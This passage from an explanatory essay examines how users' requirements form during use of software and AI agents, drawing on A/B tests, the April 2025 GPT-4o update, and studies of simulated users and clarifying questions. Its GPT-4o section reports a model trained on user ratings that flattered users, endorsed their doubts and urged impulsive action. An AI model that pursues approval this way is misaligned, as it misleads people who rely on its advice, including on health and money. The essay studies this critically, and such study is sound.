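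The results on Google's advertisements are better evidence that exposure changes users than the field studies, which couldn't show what people would have done without the new system. But they concern a habit of clicking, which isn't a requirement. People may have learned how useful the advertisements were without wanting anything new. Whether a preference formed this way is new or already existed is a separate dispute. The results also let Google predict the long-term effects of many later changes from short-term measurements, so effects that at first emerge only in use may later become predictable.

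The same design would suit the clinic's supplier. It could offer same-day rebooking to a random half of patients for six months, then withdraw it from everyone for a few weeks. If the patients who had been offered it then complained more often than the others about waiting, that would be randomised evidence that the offer had raised their expectations and so induced a requirement. Withdrawing the service would also annoy a lot of patients, so the supplier might prefer to end by giving it to everyone and asking both groups how long a wait they consider reasonable.

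Other companies look for signs of learning during ordinary tests. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a quick check used at Microsoft, where analysts usually recommend extending a test if they find that users are still adapting. They need a proper check because a graph can easily mislead them. Kohavi and colleagues show the running total from the first four days of a real test, which climbs steadily, as though users were growing to like the feature. In many cases such a rise is only noise. The early totals are based on few users and can start far from the true value. Each day's total also includes the data from earlier days, so the line moves smoothly towards the true value and looks like a trend.

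### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's tests.

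OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

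The finished update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said that it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not report sycophancy as such. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

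The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night to limit the harm |
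| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI said that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If people tend to reward agreement, the training would make the model more agreeable and the ratings would make this look like an improvement. A measure not used in the training would have been more informative.

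At Bing, the metrics rose while users were struggling, but the people who tried the updated GPT-4o may have enjoyed it, at least during a conversation. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up that afternoon and regret it after spending their savings on the plan. Neither account gives figures from the test, so it is hard to tell how many users liked the update or how much they liked it.

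The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy before the update existed. The company had no test for this requirement, so this was a failure of verification rather than a requirement that emerged only after release.

Use did make the requirement more important, though. OpenAI says that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This is appropriation on a large scale. It made flattery a matter of safety rather than style, because flattery can seriously harm someone who is deciding whether to stop taking their medicine, while flattery about marketing copy does little harm.

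### What companies changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the A/B results look good, to give more weight to what its testers notice, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. Some releases would have an extra trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback, and users would be able to choose between several default personalities.

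The promise about blocking releases is the most important and the hardest to keep, because a tester who says that a model feels wrong has no number to weigh against data showing satisfied users. The data may even be right most of the time, since people often dislike a change of tone simply because it is new. Keeping the promise will require a sacrifice from OpenAI only when it delays a model that users in the test prefer.

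The main change at Spotify, described in *Beyond Winning*, has been to count a test as successful if it yields enough valid information for a product decision, including a decision to drop the idea. About 64% of its tests succeed by this measure, compared with the 12% that win. Teams that need wins have a reason to pick metrics that are easy to move, which the new measure should discourage. But a valid decision can still rest on a poor proxy, so the 64% doesn't show how often Spotify learned what its listeners want.

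Spotify also requires every test to include guardrail metrics, measures that a change must not make worse even if it improves the main one. The company is concerned that many small losses, such as a 0.2% fall in a metric nobody was watching, add up. It expects the problem to grow as AI helps teams try more changes.

Guardrail metrics work well for harms that somebody has already thought to measure. A guardrail on the quality of search results would have caught Bing's fault. GPT-4o's flattery would have gone undetected because OpenAI had not yet built a measure of it, and only testers who talked to the model noticed anything wrong before the release.

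## Tests of language-model agents with simulated users

OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o by talking to it, but few developers can pay people to talk to an agent for thousands of test runs. Researchers therefore often use a simulated user, a program that plays the user. This is usually another language model, with instructions about what its character wants and what it may reveal.

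Most of these tests start with a complete task and remove part of it. For example, researchers could delete most of the lines in the clinic's finished specification, including the one about interpreters, and give the agent the rest. The simulated user has the deleted lines, and the agent has to ask for them.

### Details that the agent has to ask for

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, built 480 tasks of this kind in 12 programming languages. Each one works as follows:

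1. The researchers choose an open-source program that passes all its own tests, and a language model writes a full description of what the program does.
2. They cut the description down to a vague brief. The average length falls from 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words) to 276.
3. They store the missing details as separate records, each with phrases that count as asking about it.
4. A coding agent reads the brief, asks up to 16 questions and writes the program. The simulated user replies with the records that match a question, at most three at a time, or with a stock answer if none does.
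5. The researchers run the agent's program on test cases, many of which the agent has never seen.

Because the simulated user can only pass on records, it can't invent requirements or give away the original code.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the six models, passing 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, and the weakest model passed 0.8%. No model got more than 13 of the 480 programs completely right.

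The agents' questions only partly explained their low scores. GPT-5.5 uncovered about 74% of the hidden details and Claude Opus 4.8 about 70%, so both had far more information than their scores suggest. On a set of 50 smaller programs, Peng and colleagues also tried adding every hidden record to the brief, so the agents had nothing left to ask about. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original description. They apparently had trouble combining twenty or so separate answers, which were already organised in the original description.

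More questions did not reliably help either. On the smaller programs, the model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the test cases when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, though it uncovered the most details with 24. The three-point drop may be chance, since there were only 50 programs. Giving the model some test cases as files it could run made a much larger difference, raising its score from 37.4% to 61.8%. It could already have got the same examples by asking, but the files let it check its work as it went along.

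Agents seem to do better when they ask users for missing information than when they guess. In King and Flanigan's *Dialogue-SWEBench* (2026), the simulated user knows the full text of a fault report and the agent sees only a short opening request. Across four models, a standard coding agent fixed an average of 33% of the 500 faults. Two agents instructed to seek information from the user fixed 44% and 47%. There is less to find out in small problems. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed details from 750 short programming exercises, and the best agent recovered 95% of the missing premises by asking.

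All three tests cover only unstated requirements. Somebody wrote down every hidden detail before the test began, and the simulated user can supply it once the agent asks the right question. An agent that did well on them would probably have found out about the clinic's interpreters, but the tests don't measure how it would respond to a manager who doesn't know the answer to a good question.

### Users who do not know yet

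*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks an assistant for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft has a neutral, formal tone. It feels wrong to her, but she can only suggest "maybe a unique tone?" When the assistant asks what type, she isn't sure. The next draft is too emotional for her, and the one after that is too distant. After several more turns, she realises that she wants an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

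This is an unformed requirement. To train assistants to deal with such cases, Kim and colleagues built a simulated user who cannot say what she has not yet discovered. Her wishes form a tree, with broad ones at the top and more specific ones underneath. One branch for the essay is

unique tone → personal but composed → personally revealing but emotionally restrained

Let V be all the requirements in the tree and Iₜ the ones she has discovered by turn t. At the start, she has discovered only a few near the top. The ones she could discover next are

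R(Iₜ) = {v in V : the parent of v is in Iₜ, and v is not}

She can discover a requirement once she has discovered the broader one above it, and she can express only what is in Iₜ. If she knows that she wants a pet in her poem but has not discovered that it should be a cat, she can ask for another type of pet but not for a cat.

The assistant's reply, rₜ, then changes what she knows:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v in R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, v) = 1}

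A language model sets φ to 1 if the reply asks about that requirement or contains a draft that satisfies it, and to 0 otherwise. A few related but wrong options can also move a requirement from undiscovered to "emerging", when the simulated user can hint at it, and then to discovered.

Asking "what kind of tone?" fails under these rules because it does not touch any specific requirement within the user's reach, so every φ is 0 and she learns nothing. A draft must have some tone, which may match what she wants or miss in a way that helps her. A question can also succeed if it contains a possible answer, such as whether the essay should be personal but composed. Like a draft, such a question gives her something definite to accept or reject.

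During training, each reply earns a reward of

(|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(λ · max(0, n − τ), 1)

The first part counts the requirements that the reply helped the user discover. The second is a penalty for length, where n is the number of tokens in the reply, τ is the number allowed without penalty and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A reply that uncovers two requirements and has a length penalty of 0.3 scores 1.7. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a reply that uncovers at least one requirement never scores below zero.

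Kim and colleagues used these rewards to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the trained models with the original models, with the original models instructed to help users discover what they want, and with CollabLLM, a version of Llama trained largely to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the percentage of requirements that simulated users discovered in five turns, excluding requirements that all or none of the models uncovered.

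| Task | Llama: best comparison | Llama: DiscoverLLM | Qwen: best comparison | Qwen: DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

DiscoverLLM did better in five of the six comparisons, by between 1.9 and 6.9 points. Kim and colleagues report the gains as percentages of the earlier score, which makes them look larger. They also trained three or four versions of each model and compared the best version of each, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

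CollabLLM did slightly worse than the original Llama on all three tasks, which Kim and colleagues attribute to it asking questions that users could not answer. This is a weak argument against asking such questions, because the researchers had built the simulated users to be unable to answer them. Only tests with real people can show whether they would be equally unable to answer.

The study with 75 people gives modest support. Each participant wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three models: the original Qwen, Qwen with instructions to help with discovery, or DiscoverLLM. With DiscoverLLM, 84% of participants rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen and 72% for Qwen with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants' comments are more encouraging, with some writing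 that DiscoverLLM had "anticipated what I was thinking", although others found its options overwhelming.

The simulated users never drop a requirement once they have discovered it. This seems reasonable for short writing tasks, since only 4 of the 75 real conversations contained a genuine change of preference. The simulation also assumes that users discover their intents rather than construct them, which is harder to check. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated assistant can only bring out possibilities that the user is "already disposed toward". They make each tree by having a language model list the properties of an existing story, article or drawing and then restate them more and more vaguely. The right answer is therefore fixed before the conversation starts, much as in ICAE-Bench. An assistant that persuaded the user to prefer a different but equally good story would get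 no credit for it.

### Users who change their minds

An agent also has to cope when the user says one thing and later says another. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguish three kinds of change, which they illustrate with somebody looking for a restaurant in New York:

- In a reveal, the user adds a detail that was true all along, such as being vegan.
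- In a revision, the user changes a detail, for example from New York to Brooklyn.
- In a switch, the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some of the earlier details still apply.

Each test conversation is built backwards from an existing question with a known answer. The earlier turns contain invented details that the user later revises and invented tasks that the user later leaves behind, and the conversation ends with the original question. The agent's last reply can then be graded against the original answer key. The main test has two revisions and two changes of task, spread over up to seven turns.

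| Task (number of questions) | GPT-5.5 with the whole request at once | GPT-5.5 after six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (200) | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries (100) | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Search (100) | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Software faults (50) | 86.0% | 80.0% |

The fall in mathematics is striking because the questions are so easy for the model. Switches cause most of it. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% with only two switches, but 96% or 97% with only two reveals or two revisions. On software, the difference between 86% and 80% is only three tasks. The same model scored 90% with two revisions, better than with no changes, so 50 tasks are too few to measure small effects reliably. Three other models scored zero on the software tasks after six changes. One of them, GPT-5.1, often reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so its score is partly due to unfinished work.

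Agents struggle partly because they lose track of what the user wants. When Tack and colleagues restated the whole current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% when there were no changes, so old requests seem to hurt performance even when the model is given the new one in full.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentFlux, a test in which users add, replace and withdraw requirements. The test keeps a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the mark, so an agent that ignores the withdrawal loses marks. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.2% of 125 tasks fully right when it received the final request all at once, but only 18.4% after the hardest conversations. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest after the hardest conversations, at 26.4%, down from 63.2% when it received the final request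 all at once.

Conversation length alone does not explain these losses. Zhang and colleagues made a control version with the same number of turns, in which the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 for a single request, 0.734 for the long conversation without changes and 0.469 for the one with changes.

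Results on IntentFlux are worse than on Tack and colleagues' test, but IntentFlux is also a much harsher test. In a calibration run, its hardest conversations averaged 37 turns. A third of its tasks also ask for text or summaries, which count as fully right only with a perfect mark, so scores are low even without changes. Real users may rarely change their minds so often. Only four of Kim and colleagues' 75 writers changed a preference, though the writers spent only about a quarter of an hour on a task that hardly mattered to them. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) models a simulated "Mind Changer" on behaviour in real coding sessions, but its pilot covers only 11 tasks.

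One remedy is to have a second model keep a current list of what the user wants, deleting any request the user withdraws. This raised the average score on IntentFlux from 0.367 to 0.467, and a perfect list raised it to 0.549. Asking the agent to recap the conversation on a similar budget may work about as well, since the difference between the two methods was too small for the test to detect.

In both tests, the researchers decide on the changes before the conversation starts. The simulated user moves the search to Brooklyn regardless of which restaurants the agent finds. A real person might choose Brooklyn because every restaurant on the first list was an hour from home, so the agent's results would have led to the new requirement. The scores measure how well an agent keeps up with changes, but have little to do with where the changes come from.

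### When answers come too late

An agent may also receive the information it needs only after it has done most of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They took 84 versions of tasks with something missing, such as the goal or the source of the data (the input), and stopped the agents from asking questions. They then sent the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the agent typically needed with full instructions. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs with four models.

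They expected delay to matter because an agent commits itself as it works. They express this as

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the value of information that arrives at time t and C(t) is the agent's commitment. They define commitment as the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, that makes C equal to 1 after a single action that depends on the goal, so it is more sensible to think of C as a share of the whole job. If the agent has done 70% of the work that depends on the goal, learning the goal can then save at most 30% of its original value. This assumes that the agent can't undo anything.

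The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

| What was missing | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
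| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while clarifying the input keeps some value until about halfway. The main evidence for the claim about goals is the first row, which covers 18 combinations of task and model. Of these, 14 succeeded when the goal was clarified at 10% of the run, and 9 when it was clarified at 30%. These tasks take between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after one or two actions.

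On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal and clarifying the input both lost about three quarters of their value when the clarification came at 30% instead of 10%. Compared with never supplying the information, the gain fell from 0.38 to 0.10 for the goal and from 0.13 to 0.03 for the input. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can take back a message it has sent. On a third set of tasks, which imitates office work, the timing of the goal made no reliable difference. Early answers are usually better, but how much better depends on whether the agent can undo its actions.

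When models could choose when to ask the user questions, they did not ask early. In 300 separate sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so a model that asks more does not necessarily do better.

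This is a problem when the user's requirements are not yet formed. The agent needs to know the goal near the start, but the user may not be able to state it until there is something to look at, which most agents provide only at the end. Asking more questions in the first few actions would not help the clinic's manager, who may think of the urgent cases only when she sees the nineteen new dates.

A cheap early preview could solve much of this. Before it moves any appointments, the agent could show her the nineteen dates in a column and wait. If p is the chance that a preview reveals a requirement that would otherwise surface at the end, L is the cost of finding out that late and c is the cost of the preview, then the preview is worth showing when

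pL > c

If the manager needs a minute to read the column, and would need an hour to move the appointments back and apologise to the patients, the preview saves time on average when it catches a problem more than once in sixty uses. The agent can also make a useful preview before finishing the work. For a long report, it could write one page in each of two styles.

But previews have the same limits as other prototypes. A manager who sees a column of dates may remember the urgent cases but not the interpreters, unless the agent also adds a column for interpreters.

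Neither of the two studies behind the case for previews tested them on long tasks. DiscoverLLM's simulated conversations lasted five turns, and Gulati and colleagues gave their agents the correct information directly, so no user had to work it out. A direct test would have agents show a draft 10%, 30% or 50% of the way through a long job to people who had not made up their minds, and would compare how much work each group threw away.

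### How closely simulated users resemble people

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *SWE-WhatIf*, a project led by Tae Soo Kim, who also led DiscoverLLM. They used recordings of 89 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. At each point where the developer had replied, a simulated user read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. A language model then rated how similar the two replies were in content and style, and Kim and colleagues converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale.

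The simplest simulated user, which was given a list of what the developer wanted and told to play the developer, scored 26.3. In 78% of its sessions with new agents, it asked for something earlier than the real developer had, and it tended to give its whole list in the first few turns. Doing well with such a user is easier than doing well with a person, who might not mention the third item until the second was done.

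SWE-WhatIf's own simulated user scored 53.2, the highest of those tested, and 44.9 when it had to write three replies in a row. It works from a list of the developer's wishes, which records what would satisfy each one and what in the session led the developer to raise or drop it. For example, if the developer had complained that the agent saved its changes to the project too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent does the same.

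To check SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, Kim and colleagues reran each session with two agents. One repeated the actions that the developer had objected to, and the other avoided them. The second agent should win because it gives the user less to correct. It won 66% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, counting ties as half a win, but only 51% to 56% with the three rival designs, where chance would give 50%. Many tests that rank agents may therefore miss differences that would matter to a real user.

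Sixteen people also read conversations between coding agents and simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found their simulated version too formal, and three thought it kept insisting on a point that they would have let go. In about half of the sessions in the main test, the simulated user also asked for extra work that the real developer had never requested, such as another review of the changes.

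Kim and colleagues also used their simulated users to rank five models newer than those in the tests of changing requests. GPT-6 Sol came first on 35 tasks in which no request depended on something that happened during the work, but fourth on 23 tasks that included such requests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved from fourth to first. Each model did each task only once, so the exact order might change if the tests were repeated. Still, a company that chose an agent using only tasks with fixed requirements could easily pick the wrong one for users who think of new requirements as they go along.

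These simulated users still ask only for what the developer asked for in the recording, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, even if a different agent's work would have given the developer a different idea. Suppose the clinic had recorded the receptionist only while she used a diary that hid cancelled slots. The simulated receptionist would never ask for a waiting list, and an agent whose diary showed the cancelled slots would get no credit for showing them.

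## Studies of people working with language-model agents

Real users can ask for things that nobody wrote down before the work began. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of developers working with coding agents on their own public projects. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each session with the code it produced, and had agreed to share the records. By September 2026, the collection's second version contained almost 18,000 sessions from 589 people.

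About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In these sessions, users pushed back in about half of turns, interrupting the agent in 4.5% and objecting to its finished work in another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

Developers also push back for reasons other than discovering a new requirement. If a user reports that a button still doesn't work, the agent has made a mistake, and the requirement was already part of the request. The label "correction" covers both "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests", although only the second reflects a change of mind. Likewise, the clinic's manager would be correcting the agent whether she reminded it about the interpreters or decided, after seeing the new dates, to keep the urgent cases this week.

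Baumann and colleagues also labelled whole sessions, distinguishing users who correct how the agent pursues a stable goal from those who change the goal. One developer, for example, wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it. Changing the goal was the main pattern in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that went into the project, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common pattern was a series of precise corrections towards the same goal.

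These percentages don't measure how often new requirements appear, because people can form a requirement without changing their goal. The receptionist who asks for a waiting list still wants a booking system. The labels also describe the dominant pattern in a session, so a single change of mind in a long session might not count. If a developer changes her mind overnight and then starts a new session, that change might not count either.

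Language models assigned the labels, with mixed accuracy. On 100 sessions that people had also labelled, the model chose the right type of user 69% of the time. Such errors matter most for rare types. If the model wrongly put 3% of the other sessions into the goal-changing group, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 4.6% of sessions in that group. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

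The collection is probably missing some of the most interesting sessions, because it has no record of those in which a developer throws away everything the agent wrote, perhaps after realising that she wants something else. Tests built from such recordings are likely to leave out even more changes of goal. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into test tasks, and one condition was that the user's goal was clear.

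### What a user's acceptance shows

Agents rarely ask questions, so an obvious improvement is to make them ask more. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect what users do with the assistant's answer. They gave 180 people recruited online three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

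Each scenario came with three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Each person received three answers, one of which met all the requirements, while the other two each broke one. In the smart lock scenario, for instance, someone might say she would rather install the lock herself. A faulty answer would fit that preference but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive, when the scenario required installation within one week.

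| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which people pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for pointing out the fault. Zheng and colleagues estimate a 23% reduction in reading time after allowing for differences between people and scenarios.

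Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant followed the preferences of the people it had asked, while the others got an option chosen at random. Requests for a different option because of personal taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a suitable answer, but neither corrects a fault such as a lock arriving late. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the fault concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43% when it didn't. They may have regarded those topics as settled.

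The figures also show how little an acceptance proves. Suppose an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone reads it. If a user who wasn't asked any questions accepts it, the chance that it is right rises to

61 / (61 + 39) = 61%

and if she was asked questions, it rises to

76 / (76 + 52) = 59%

Answering questions therefore made people more likely to accept an answer, but their acceptance was no better evidence that the answer was correct. Their rejections did become better evidence that an answer was faulty. People who had answered questions rejected 48% of faulty answers and 24% of correct ones, a ratio of two to one, compared with 61% and 39% for the others.

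Participants had the requirements in front of them and instructions to check the answers against them. They also had little at stake, and people choosing a real flat would probably read more carefully. But a real user may accept work that breaks a requirement she hasn't thought of, and she wouldn't discover this by checking the listed requirements, however carefully. If the manager approves nineteen new dates, she has noticed nothing wrong with them, but some patients may still have no interpreter.

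Developers in *SWE-chat* seem to have accepted code in this way. They kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, and 56% where they shared the writing. Yet a program that scans for known kinds of security weakness found 0.47 new instances per 1,000 lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second. One of the program's rules produced a third of the warnings, and some warnings may be harmless. Still, most developers would presumably say they want secure code if asked.

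A company that counts accepted answers as satisfied requirements will therefore overestimate how well its agent is doing, and the error may grow if the company makes the agent ask more questions. High ratings, such as those in the DiscoverLLM user study, can mislead in the same way unless somebody also checks the work.

### Criteria that change during grading

Even a careful user may find that her standards change as she grades a model's output. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine programmers use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. In the standard task, a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other things in 100 tweets. The programmers chose criteria for good results and graded some of them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The tool then looked for checks that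 agreed with their grades.

The participants needed criteria to grade the results, but had to grade some results before they could put their criteria into words. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad result, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any result that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One programmer said "it's hard to know until you see it", which is almost exactly Boehm's phrase.

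A new criterion that someone adds after seeing an unexpected failure looks like an unformed requirement, although it could be an unstated one that the failure brought to mind. But the two programmers who relaxed "all" to "most" presumably still preferred results without mistakes and were adjusting to what the model could do, much as companies once adjusted their payroll procedures to fit cheap software. One of them also twice reported giving a bad grade to a result that didn't seem bad, only to be consistent with earlier grades. So not every change of criteria is a discovery about what people want.

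Preparation also helped more than one would expect from the circular problem. Seven of the nine participants asked the tool to suggest criteria before they had graded anything, and eight were pleased that the suggestions reflected what they wanted. Some regretted not looking at results first, but a good list of suggestions had already covered much of what they needed.

Later studies confirmed that people revise their criteria. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some participants made their criteria more specific as they worked and others made them broader. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts criteria drift as established, but argues that collecting criteria from individual outputs is not enough for scoring, because people's rules have to cover every case and explain why one deserves a higher score than another.

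It is less clear how much of the drift in people's criteria would have happened anyway, or with different outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asked experts and lay users for criteria before and after they saw a model's outputs. The experts drew on their knowledge to write detailed criteria from the start. Both groups adapted their criteria after seeing the outputs, and the researchers wondered whether people were refining their standards or just reacting to those particular outputs.

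People are also inconsistent when they rate the same idea more than once. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that it would come up again. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a 0-to-10 scale, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a shift of more than about 4.4 points would be convincing evidence that one person's opinion had changed. But the importance the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable.

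Someone who grades the same work differently in March and April may not have any new criteria. The programmers using EvalGen provided better evidence of new criteria than a changed grade, since they said what they wanted to change and why. But Shankar and colleagues had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about its criteria without seeing any results.

### Reacting to plans and rewritten requests

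One of the easiest previews for an agent to offer is a rewording of the user's request. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 software students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new program for writing code. GPT-4o rewrote each requirement, using what the participants had told the researchers about their experience. Participants said that 43% of the 130 rewrites included something important they had left out, and that 35% helped them understand their own requirement. They found mistakes in 5%.

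The additions could have been requirements that participants already had but hadn't stated, or ones they hadn't yet formed, and participants would have had trouble telling which. Someone who finds a sensible addition obvious on reading it can't easily know whether she would have said the same five minutes earlier. Mircea and colleagues also had no comparison group, and people who reread their own requirements after a break might have added details too.

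The ten experienced participants reported six mistakes in 50 rewritten requirements, while the sixteen less experienced ones reported one in 80. The model may have made more mistakes on experts' requests, but it is also plausible that the less experienced participants missed some, just as people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues accepted many faulty answers.

Showing users an agent's plan before it acts helps only if they can recognise what is wrong with the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people reviewed an agent's plans for everyday tasks, and many trusted the plans for high-risk tasks even though all of those plans were imperfect. Letting users edit the plan improved it in one task, where the original contained a grammar error.

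Developers working on their own projects do seem to use plans in this way. In *SWE-chat*, 14.7% of interrupted turns stopped just after the agent had finished a plan, although at most about 1.3% of all turns contained a finished plan. These developers redirected the agent before it changed any code, when doing so took little effort. The figures don't show whether they had thought of something new or had only noticed that the agent had misunderstood them.

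A research agent could also list its criteria for the user to approve before it starts, as *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) proposes. If the clinic's manager asked for the best interpreting agency, the agent might reply that it would compare prices and languages, and she could add that the clinic often needs someone at a day's notice. The paper leaves the question of when this review is worth the effort to a future user study.

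Approving a plan could have the same side effect as answering questions. A manager who has agreed to a plan may feel that the matter is settled and look less carefully at the finished work. Researchers could test this by repeating Zheng and colleagues' experiment with plans instead of questions.

### What people delegate as they gain experience

Suppose the manager has used an agent for six months and now has it write to every patient who misses an appointment, which she didn't ask for at the start. At least four reasons could explain the change, and more than one could apply.

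| Explanation | What happened at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | She always wanted the letters, but nobody had time to write them |
| Learning | She has worked out how to describe a letter that doesn't sound cold |
| A better model | Earlier models often got the dates wrong |
| A new want | She thought of the letters only after the agent listed the missed appointments |

A record of her requests would look the same in all four cases. Only the last could be an induced requirement, and even then she might have had the same idea if a receptionist had shown her the list.

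An Anthropic study examined how much autonomy users give Claude Code as they gain experience. Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user turns this off. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They may have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

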